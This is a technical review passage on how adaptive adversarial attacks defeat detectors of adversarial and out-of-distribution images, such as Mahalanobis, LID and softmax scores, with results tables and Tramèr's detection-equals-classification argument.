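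Lu and colleagues also tried a related attack that tends to change fewer pixels. The detector caught only 43% of one version of it on CIFAR-10, even at the lowest confidence and after training on that attack. They then made adversarial digits using a different network, which required no access to the defended one, and passed them to the defended network. In the strongest case, the detector caught 31%, and the defended network classified under 1% of the images correctly.

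### When designers attack their own detectors

Designers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks after critics urged them to. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of published defences with such a test rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then picked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

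Five of the thirteen defenses included a detector. One of these, *The Odds are Odd*, assumed that adversarial images are fragile. Its detector added random noise to an image and measured how the gaps between the logits changed. It flagged the image if the noise pulled the prediction strongly towards another class. The paper reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

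Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. One is large when noise often changes the network's answer, and the other is large when the network is unusually confident. Standard attacks trip one or the other. PGD pushes confidence as high as it can, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop at the edge of the class, where a little noise is enough to change the answer. A good attack needs an image that is ordinary in both respects, and an easy way to get one is to copy an ordinary image. So they took a normal picture x_t from another class and searched, within the budget, for an altered image x′ that minimised

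‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z stands for the full list of logits. The altered image fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise. Averaging the logits over random noise during the search brought detection down to 0%, less than the false-alarm rate on normal images.

The same attack works one layer further in, where it applies to every detector in the Mahalanobis family. Another of the thirteen defences ran images through a fixed feature extractor, then a classifier made of three networks, and finally a check for unusual class probabilities. Attacking that check directly failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted only the feature extractor, matching the extracted features to those of a normal image from another class, and succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. If two images have the same features, any score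 computed from those features alone is also the same, whether it is a distance, a density or an energy, so the attacker doesn't have to know which score the defender chose.

In practice, the budget limits how close the match can be. A close match is also harder to achieve on networks that have had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels.

A third detector was built for speech recognition. It transcribed the first part of a recording, transcribed the whole, and checked that the two transcripts agreed. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, including one close to what Tramèr and colleagues considered the right attack. But that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, the same warning sign as with LID. A careful reimplementation fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median distortion rose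 from 41 to 46, on a scale where sound values span 65,536 levels.

Small errors in an attack can greatly change its success rate. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tested its detector with an attack that combined four loss terms without weighting them properly, and used a custom version of PGD that didn't normalise the gradient. In one test, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, although the two losses usually give rates within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched along the line between the original image and a high-confidence adversarial one for a point that passed both of the detector's checks.

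The best of the five detectors itself used adversarial training. It had one detector for each class, trained to reject altered images from the other classes. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to hold, but the attack the designers had tested it with had a subtle flaw. After fooling the classifier into labelling an image "truck", for example, the attack went on to raise the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest. Only the truck detector could reject the image at that point, so the attack could use part of its perturbation budget on fooling a detector that didn't affect the decision.

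After correcting this, Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence, and from 55% to 37% for the other, at a 5% false-alarm rate. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about another percentage point. So this detector kept some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training gives a classifier with no detector.

None of these attacks required new techniques. The detectors' designers lacked a loss function that matched the attacker's goal, and they did not persist in finding out why an attack had failed, which is hard to do when you hope it will fail.

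### Two goals, one budget

There is a technical reason why attacks on detectors go wrong so easily. An attacker who wants only to fool a classifier can push one loss as far as the budget allows. With a detector present, the image must satisfy two conditions at once, and the usual approach adds them into a single quantity to minimise:

L_classifier(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here g is the detector's score, which the attacker must push below the detector's threshold, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too small, the search finds images that fool the classifier but set off the detector. If λ is too large, it finds images that pass the detector but still get the right label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the second failure "perturbation waste", because the attacker has used perturbation budget to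 push the detector's score far below the threshold when just below would have been enough.

Trying several values of λ doesn't always help, because the right balance can change as the search moves away from the original photograph. In the worst case, no single value works throughout.

Bryniarski and colleagues offered two remedies. Their *selective* attack drops λ and works on one condition at a time. Each step targets the classifier until the image is in the target class, then the detector. If the image leaves the target class, the attack switches back to the classifier.

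This can stall if progress on one condition undoes progress on the other. The *orthogonal* attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. For an image with two pixel values, the best direction for fooling the classifier might be (1, 1), and the best direction for evading the detector might be (−1, 0). A step along (1, 1) raises the first value, but evading the detector requires lowering it. Removing that part leaves (0, 1), which still helps fool the classifier and, for a small enough step, doesn't change the detector's score.

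They tried the attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, two of which use activations. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise the activation patterns that adversarial images cause. The honeypot defence deliberately plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, then flags any image whose activations resemble the known pattern of one. The third detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second network given a transformed version of the image. The fourth checks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in pictures.

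The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen class and escaped detection. The figures for the new attacks are at a 5% false-alarm rate. Where Bryniarski and colleagues ran both new attacks, the table shows the result of the more successful one.

| Detector | Designers' own tests | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
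| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Transformed-image comparison | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the larger budget, accuracy was therefore 0% for all four protected classifiers. Bryniarski and colleagues report detection AUROCs below 0.5, meaning the detectors tended to rate the attack images as more normal than real ones. Even when the detection threshold was strict enough to reject half of all normal images, the better attack still succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time at that budget.

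The designers of the honeypot defence and of Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the attack images got past their detectors. The steganalysis result is somewhat weaker evidence because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final classifier. The rebuilt detector's AUROC was almost exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Neither attack was better in every case. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%. Running only the orthogonal attack would have made the detector look much more robust than it was. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly for this reason.

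### What a robust detector would imply

By 2021, attackers who knew about the detectors had defeated many of them, but these individual cases didn't rule out that a later detector would survive. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gave a general argument for doubting that one would.

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks, apart from the amount of computation and a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Most researchers had assumed that detection was easier, since a detector only has to flag a problem, not recover the right answer.

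A classifier with a detector is *robust* on a photograph x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels each image within distance ε of x. The theorem shows that any such system can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust on the same photographs at distance ε/2.

The new classifier works like this. Given an image x̂, it runs the original system. If the system accepts x̂, the new classifier gives the same label. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the system accepts, and gives that image's label. (If there is none, it guesses.)

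Now suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to make x̂.

1. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x.
2. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty. The original photograph x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts x.
3. The search may find a different image, x′. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x.
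4. The system labels correctly every image that it accepts within ε of x. The label of x′ is therefore correct.

So the new classifier is right wherever the old system was robust, and its error rate under attack at ε/2 is no higher than the old system's at ε. Engineers use the same reasoning to show that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an image x̂ that is within ε of the original image x but has the wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the right label, so the detector must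 reject x̂. The detector also rejects normal photographs on which the classifier is not robust.

Nobody could run the new classifier in practice, because it would have to search every image within a given distance, across thousands of pixel values. A sceptic can therefore doubt that the theorem matters, arguing that human vision is already a robust classifier, so the existence of another that nobody can run is no surprise.

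Tramèr answers that the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images and falls short only on new ones. Nobody knows how to use extra computation at test time to gain the missing robustness. Tramèr presents this part of the argument as a judgement about the state of the field. A new method for using that computation would weaken the argument, but the proof would still hold.

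The result gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. Suppose researchers claim that a new detector has 90% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If they are right, a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 must also exist, but the best one trained without outside data had about 79%. Either the researchers have made a breakthrough in classification, or they tested their detector with too weak an attack.

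Tramèr ran this check on 14 published detectors. Where the designers had not reported accuracy under attack, he estimated a lower bound by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. These are four of the detectors, with distances measured either in total or per pixel value:

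| Detector | Images | Claimed distance | Accuracy that the results imply | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |

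Another of the 14 had withstood its designers' own adaptive attacks on MNIST, which could change an image by a total distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change that much can replace a 3 with a real 8, which a working detector should accept, so the reported success must mean that the attack was poor.

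The detector from *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed the check, even though Tramèr and colleagues had cut its detection rate to 0%. Passing means only that the claim made for a detector is not wildly out of line with what classifiers can do, and is no evidence that the detector works.

Many of the designers never claimed worst-case robustness. The 2018 figures for the Mahalanobis detector came from oblivious attacks, and Ma and colleagues said that LID was not mainly a defence. Tramèr treated results against a fixed set of attacks as if they held against every attack. For these detectors, the check therefore shows that readers should not take the published numbers as worst-case results, but it does not show that the designers made a false claim.

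Results with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, distance must obey the triangle inequality used in step 3. Total and per-pixel distances do, but the size of a sticker placed on an image, measured as the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not, so the theorem doesn't cover sticker attacks measured that way. Second, rejecting a normal photograph must count as an error, since otherwise a detector could be "robust" by rejecting everything. Third, the attacker must be free to choose any image within the budget. A detector can still be useful against attackers who don't know about it, or who lack the skill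 or access to evade it.

None of the four re-evaluations attacked the Mahalanobis detector itself. The case against it as a defence rests on the theorem and on the feature-matching attack, which should work on any score computed from the matched layer. Lee and colleagues' full version combines several layers, however, which gives the attacker more to match. The newest detectors in these works date from 2021, so there is no adaptive test here of a detector proposed in 2025 or 2026. The theorem also applies to newer detectors, so one that reports high accuracy at some budget can still be compared with the best classifier at half that budget.

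The theorem requires every photograph to have a correct label that the search can recover. An unfamiliar image, such as an apple shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so the proof does not apply to detectors meant to reject such images.

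## Can a small change to an image defeat an out-of-distribution detector?

Yes, and a change of 1/255 to each pixel value is often enough. In experiments, detectors of unfamiliar images have done no better than the detectors of adversarial images described in the last section. The attacker's task is also simpler, because someone who wants a CIFAR-10 system to accept a photograph of an apple doesn't care which of the ten labels it gets. The whole perturbation can therefore be used to change the detector's score.

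### Passing a mailbox, rejecting a stop sign

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can wrongly accept an OOD image or wrongly reject an in-distribution one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested attacks that cause each error in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, while earlier work had looked almost entirely at getting OOD images accepted. Their example is a system that reads traffic signs. An attacker can alter a picture of a mailbox until the detector accepts it, and the classifier then has to label it as some kind of sign, perhaps a stop sign. An attacker can also alter a picture of a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, and the system then ignores the sign.

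Both attacks are ordinary PGD with a loss that depends on the detector. Against a softmax detector, the attacker who wants an OOD image accepted minimises the entropy of the class probabilities p_k:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With ten classes, entropy is about 2.3 when every class is equally likely and 0 when one class has all the probability. Lowering the entropy therefore raises the network's confidence. To get a normal image rejected, the attacker instead minimises −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k, where K is the number of classes. This loss is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so the search drives confidence down towards 1/K.

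Chen and colleagues also attacked the full, multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which uses logistic regression to turn the weighted distances from its layers into one probability that the image is normal. The attacker follows the gradient of that probability, raising it for an OOD image and lowering it for a normal one, so the layers don't need separate attacks.

Each attack took ten steps within a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The table shows results when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, averaged over six OOD collections. The traffic-sign data is a German benchmark with 43 types of sign.

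| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR@95 | Traffic signs, AUROC | Traffic signs, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.916 → 0.103 | 52% → 100% | 0.985 → 0.733 | 1% → 98% |
| ODIN | 0.939 → 0.285 | 26% → 93% | 0.988 → 0.754 | 1% → 76% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 → 0.325 | 31% → 90% | 0.983 → 0.705 | 1% → 100% |

On CIFAR-10, all three detectors fell well below chance. The AUROC results were less severe on traffic signs, but at the usual threshold the Mahalanobis detector still let through every attacked OOD image. When Chen and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 4/255, AUROC fell below 0.08 on traffic signs and to about 0.01 or less on CIFAR-10.

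A more careful attacker could probably have done better at 1/255. The attack on the Mahalanobis detector left out the detector's pre-processing step, and the softmax loss ignored ODIN's temperature and pre-processing. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so the gap between ODIN and Mahalanobis under attack is weak evidence that either detector is more robust.

Chen and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, again at 1/255, and passed the resulting images to the detectors. With thresholds that flag 5% of normal images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% of the adversarial ones, softmax 10.8% and ODIN 4.0%. They think detectors should treat these images as normal, because a slightly altered dog is still a dog. Lee and colleagues, however, had offered the Mahalanobis detector as a way to catch such images, so the two groups differ on what a detector should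 flag.

### Why an AUROC can fall to zero

A budget of 1/255 is small by the standards of the adversarial-examples literature. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and includes examples of altered images that look the same as the originals. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images came from eight collections of handwritten digits, small ImageNet photographs, scenes, birds, flowers and household objects. A ten-step PGD attack targeted each detector's score, first on the normal images, then on the OOD images, then on both.

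The strongest detectors before the attack read a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with the same kind of architecture that language models use. These are its AUROCs with three of the scores:

| Score | No attack | Attack on normal images | Attack on OOD images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
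| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from nearly perfect to 0.000, which means that in practically every pair of one normal and one out-of-distribution image, it rated the normal image as more anomalous.

The ten invented images from the start of this report show how this happens. The normal ones scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 and the OOD ones 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, for an AUROC of 0.92. Suppose an attacker can move any score by 5.5. If the attacker lowers only the OOD scores, they become −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the AUROC drops to 0.36. Raising only the normal scores also gives 0.36. If the attacker does both, the lowest normal score is 6.5 and the highest OOD score is 4.5, so the AUROC is 0.

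Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe attacking both normal and out-of-distribution images as effectively doubling the budget, because AUROC depends on the gap between their scores and each image can move by up to 8/255. Their results suggest that doubling may even understate the difference. With both sides under attack at only 4/255, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was already 0.004, far below what either one-sided attack achieved at 8/255. This happens because the first half of a one-sided budget causes most of the drop in AUROC. An attack on normal images alone at 4/255 had already cut it to 0.260.

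An AUROC of 0 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly but rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't solve the problem, because the reversed detector would be wrong about nearly every unattacked image.

Someone smuggling in an OOD image usually has no control over other people's normal images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say in an appendix that the one-sided results, where only the OOD images are attacked, are the more reasonable guide to practice, and that they included the two-sided ones to show how far the scores can move. The one-sided figures, 0.136 and 0.495, are both bad. A detector gets an AUROC of 0.495 if attacked OOD images score about the same as unaltered normal ones, which is all the attacker needs, so that figure is not a sign of partial robustness.

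The gap between 0.136 and 0.495 probably arises because the Mahalanobis score gives most weight to directions in which normal images hardly vary. An attacker who wants a normal image rejected only has to disturb a few of those directions, while one who wants an OOD image accepted has to shrink every large deviation at once. Softmax has the opposite weakness, since an attacker can easily raise the network's confidence in an OOD image.

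Researchers testing earlier defences had often missed these failures because they attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector still worked. For one such defence, the detector's AUROC was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier, but 0.544 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector itself.

### Does a better detector resist better?

Detecting near-OOD images requires features that capture what a picture shows, because its style doesn't distinguish it from in-distribution images. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested whether such features are also harder to fool. The model was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the near-OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs. With the Mahalanobis score, it had an AUROC of 0.980, slightly above the human benchmark of about 0.96 that Fort cites.

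The attack took 30 steps on each of 128 out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Each step shifted every pixel value by 0.0003 in the direction that lowered the image's Mahalanobis score. One photograph of an airplane started at about 2,800, a typical score for the OOD images, and fell to about 600 after changes too small to see. Normal images cluster around 1,000, so the detector now rated the airplane as more normal than most images from the training classes.

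At 1/255, the AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.943 to 0.275. A detector built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, did worse still. It compares an image with the names of the normal and OOD classes, and its AUROC dropped from 0.947 to below 0.10. The two Mahalanobis scores gave these results:

| Task | Pixels the attacker could change | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
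| Near-OOD (CIFAR-10) | 384 × 384 | 0.980 → 0.413 | 0.971 → 0.718 |
| Near-OOD (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 | 0.980 → 0.931 | 0.971 → 0.901 |
| Far-OOD (house numbers) | 384 × 384 | 0.994 → 0.345 | 0.972 → 0.432 |

In the main near-OOD test, detection performance fell by 0.25 with relative Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.57 with the ordinary distance and 0.67 with softmax. Fort does not establish why, but the formula suggests a reason. The relative score subtracts a distance that ignores class from the ordinary one, and the two nearly cancel in directions where the classes hardly differ. An attacker who moves the features along those directions lowers both distances but barely changes the relative score.

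On the far-OOD task the relative score still lost less, but both scores fell below chance. A nearly perfect result without an attacker did not prevent this. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector detected house numbers more reliably than CIFAR-10 photographs when there was no attacker, but less reliably under attack. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD tasks are more vulnerable.

The attack did less damage in the row for 32 × 32 pixels, where it could change only the original small CIFAR photographs. The detectors lost just 0.05 to 0.07, and the ordinary distance held up slightly better than the relative one. In the main test, the attack changed versions that Fort had enlarged to the transformer's input size of 384 × 384 pixels, which have 144 times as many pixel values. The ranking of the two distances thus depends on which version of the image the attacker controls. The smaller loss fits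 the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. A system that accepts full-size photographs lets the attacker change the larger number of pixels.

Fort's attack was also fairly weak. It recorded each score when the largest pixel change reached 1/255, whereas PGD would have kept searching within that limit. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran tests at 8/255 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and relative Mahalanobis had no advantage when they attacked OOD images (0.446 against 0.495).

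Averaging the scores of two different networks helped somewhat. With the ordinary distance, each network alone had an AUROC of about 0.55 under attack, and the pair had 0.687. With the relative distance, the pair had 0.786. Fort's table gives the loss in this last case as 9 points, but the AUROCs before and after the attack differ by 19.

### Changes that are not pixel noise

All of these attacks need the network's gradients and add faint noise, so a defender might try to stop them by keeping the network secret or filtering out the noise. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses neither gradients nor faint noise. The attacker sees only the score that the detector returns for each image and searches at random, favouring changes that lower it.

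In one version, the attacker can change only the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of an OOD photograph. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, these changes cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on house numbers from 0.993 to 0.484. In another version, the attacker searches among new pictures of house numbers made by an image generator, which cut the AUROC to 0.169. With photographs of faces as the OOD images, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.064 under colour changes and to 0.046 with generated faces.

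CSI, which combines several measures on features that a network learned without class labels, did better. Its AUROC on house numbers was still 0.992 under colour changes and 0.893 when the house numbers were generated, but small pixel perturbations cut it from 0.998 to 0.630. At least seven of the detectors in the study had scored almost perfectly on house numbers before the attacks, so a buyer could not have used that standard test to tell which would withstand them.

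### An image of noise that is still a "truck"

A large change to an image can be as much of a problem as a small one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack. The attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and must change it by at least a set amount without changing the network's label. Each step lowers the ordinary classification loss for that label. If the altered image ends up closer to the original than the required distance, the attack moves it back out to that distance.

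Borji measures the size of a change as the total distance across all pixel values. The largest setting, 16, is about as large as the content of the image. On CIFAR-10, large distances turn the image into a patch of coloured noise that the network still labels "truck" with a confidence of almost 1. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the original images, 63% at a distance of 5 and 8% at 16, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

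Borji then ran the detectors on a ResNet-18, a common image network, with thresholds that raised false alarms on 5% of separate normal images. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged 0% of the altered images at every distance. The attack makes this almost inevitable, because lowering the classification loss raises the correct logit relative to the others. That raises softmax confidence, and the softmax detector flags only images with low confidence. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of the altered images, even at a distance of 1, compared with 70% of real house-number images.

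This is about as clear a case for reading features instead of logits as the literature offers. It didn't survive an attacker who knew about the detector. Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's objective, so that the search minimised

classification loss + λ · Mahalanobis distance

while still keeping the image about 12 units from the original. At that distance the volunteers had recognised only 9% of the images.

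| Weight λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label kept | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 11% |
| Flagged by the detector under attack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by the held-out detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tiny weight on the distance to the training features cut detection from 100% to 0% without reducing the attack's success rate or the size of the change. Only much larger weights made the attack less successful, because the search then moved closer to the training features without producing the label the attack needed.

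The most useful result comes from the held-out detector, which Borji fitted on different images and did not use in the attack. It still missed every attacked image. The attacker therefore doesn't need the detector's class means or covariance matrix, only to know that the system measures this kind of distance. However, both detectors used features from the same network, and the attacker had full access to it.

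Other designs failed as well. A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class flagged 95% of the images from the original attack and none from the adaptive one, even though the attack had targeted the shared-covariance detector. A detector at an earlier layer still caught 22%, but it caught none after Borji included that layer in the attack. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the direction of feature vectors flagged 0% from the beginning. The altered images' feature vectors evidently pointed in a normal direction and were abnormal only in properties that this detector ignores.

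The version of the detector with separate covariance matrices flagged every adaptive image when Borji set its threshold on the same images used to fit it. It did so because it flagged most images, including 77% of new normal ones. When Borji set the threshold on separate images, the detector no longer resisted the attack.

The 100% detection rate before adaptation also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught 1% of the altered images at a distance of 1 and 50% at a distance of 16. At a distance of about 12 it caught 43%. The adaptive attack reduced this to 0%, and a held-out detector caught 1%.

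Five volunteers are very few, and Borji treats their answers as a pilot for a proper study. The ImageNet tests used ten of its 1,000 classes, and the adaptive results all come from CIFAR-10. A more important limit for detection is that the volunteers saw images from the attack without the distance term. Pulling an image's features back towards its class might also make it look more like that class. If people would recognise the adaptive images as trucks, the detector is right to accept them. The total distance stayed the same, which makes this less likely, but nobody has shown the adaptive images to volunteers.

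### Robustness to an attacker who isn't trying

Evidence for the robustness of some new detectors still comes from oblivious attacks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from a trained classifier: a version of the energy score, an estimate of the smallest feature change that would alter the prediction, and a measure of how much the prediction shifts when the image is flipped or cropped. The idea is that an attack that leaves one signal normal will probably disturb another.

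They made adversarial ImageNet photographs using ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, then tested how well each detector could distinguish them from untouched photographs. TriScore had the best average AUROC among 16 methods on all four networks, but its averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, which is still poor. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.55 to 0.59, little better than guessing. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, a detector of unfamiliar images should not flag these photographs, so the test provides little evidence about whether TriScore would resist an attack on a real OOD image.

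Gursoy and Mansard explicitly limit their claim to attackers who ignore the detector. In an appendix, they ran an adaptive attack on 2,000 images per network, with a budget of 4/255. The attacker raised the classifier's loss while lowering the TriScore, with a weight λ on lowering the TriScore. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector failed to flag, at a 5% false-alarm rate. RegNet is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and the other two are transformers.

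| Weight λ | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (oblivious) | 77% | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 25% | 31% |

On Swin-T, the detector looked most useful against the oblivious attack, which got past it only 16% of the time, but the adaptive attack got past it 99% of the time. The same altered images also got past the energy and softmax detectors, although Gursoy and Mansard had not aimed the attack at either.

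The row for λ = 2 shows how a poorly weighted attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. The attack was designed with full knowledge of TriScore, but it used too much of its perturbation budget on evading the detector and too little on fooling the classifier, a problem Bryniarski and colleagues had described as "perturbation waste". On three of the four networks, it did worse than the attack that ignored TriScore. If Gursoy and Mansard had tried only that weight, they could have reported an adaptive attack that failed on more than two-thirds of the images.

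## How well do the detectors spot unfamiliar images that resemble the training data?

The detectors are considerably worse at spotting these images than images in a different style, even when nobody is attacking them. On a CIFAR-10 network, Kamoi and Kobayashi measured an AUROC of 0.939 for the Mahalanobis detector with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on photographs from CIFAR-10, which show other objects in the same style. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.749, lower than the 0.801 for plain softmax confidence.

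### Why the distance misses a familiar style

Kamoi and Kobayashi had split the squared distance into a sum over uncorrelated directions and found that house numbers stand out in the directions where normal images hardly vary. Ren and colleagues split the distance in the same way for their CIFAR-100 network and found the opposite. The CIFAR-10 photographs were further away than normal images only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions, the two groups had about the same average distance.

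They conjecture that the 120 directions separate one kind of object from another, while the other directions describe what all the photographs have in common. A picture of a house number lacks some of those common properties, but a photograph of an unfamiliar object has them, so the photograph differs from the training data only in the 120 directions.

The uninformative directions make detection worse because they add noise to the squared distance. Suppose normal and unfamiliar images have the same distribution along 500 directions. If the features are Gaussian, each direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 2, so together they add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the content of an unfamiliar image adds another 30, the AUROC is only about 0.75. With 20 uninformative directions instead of 500, the AUROC would be above 0.99.

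### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues remove this noise by subtracting a second distance, which ignores the classes. Let μ_0 be the mean of all the training features and C_0 their covariance around that one mean. The background distance and the relative score are

d_0(x) = (f(x) − μ_0)ᵀ C_0⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_0)

relative score(x) = min_k d_k(x) − d_0(x)

where d_k is the ordinary squared distance to class k. The subtraction amounts to a comparison of two probabilities. For a Gaussian, the log-probability of the features is −d/2 plus a constant, so

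log p_k − log p_0 = −½ (d_k − d_0) + constant

A low relative score therefore means that the features fit the nearest class much better than they fit the training data as a whole.

The noise cancels because the overall covariance C_0 equals the within-class covariance C plus the covariance of the class means. If every class has the same mean along some direction, the second term is zero there, so the two distances use the same mean and variance and their contributions cancel. In directions where the class means are spread out, C_0 is larger than C, so the background distance is smaller and subtracting it leaves most of the class distance.

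The earlier two-feature example shows this. Its classes were centred on (0, 0) and (8, 0), with a within-class variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is (4, 0), and the overall variance is 4 + 16 = 20 in the first feature and still 0.25 in the second.

| Point | Distance to nearest class | Background distance | Relative score |
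|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 2), off in the low-variance direction | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 0), halfway between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The ordinary distance ranks (0, 2) as the most anomalous of the three points. The relative score ranks (4, 0) first and gives (0, 2) the same value as a class mean. So the subtraction also discards any real anomaly that shows up only in those directions. This may explain why, before any attack, Fort's transformer detected house numbers slightly better with the ordinary distance than with the relative one.

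In a simulation where only one dimension distinguished the unfamiliar data, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.831 for the ordinary distance and 1.00 for the relative one. On real data the gains ranged from large to negative:

| Normal data and unfamiliar data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
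| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Genetic sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Same transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on the normal dataset, improved the detector far more than the new formula did. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features, leaving little noise to subtract.

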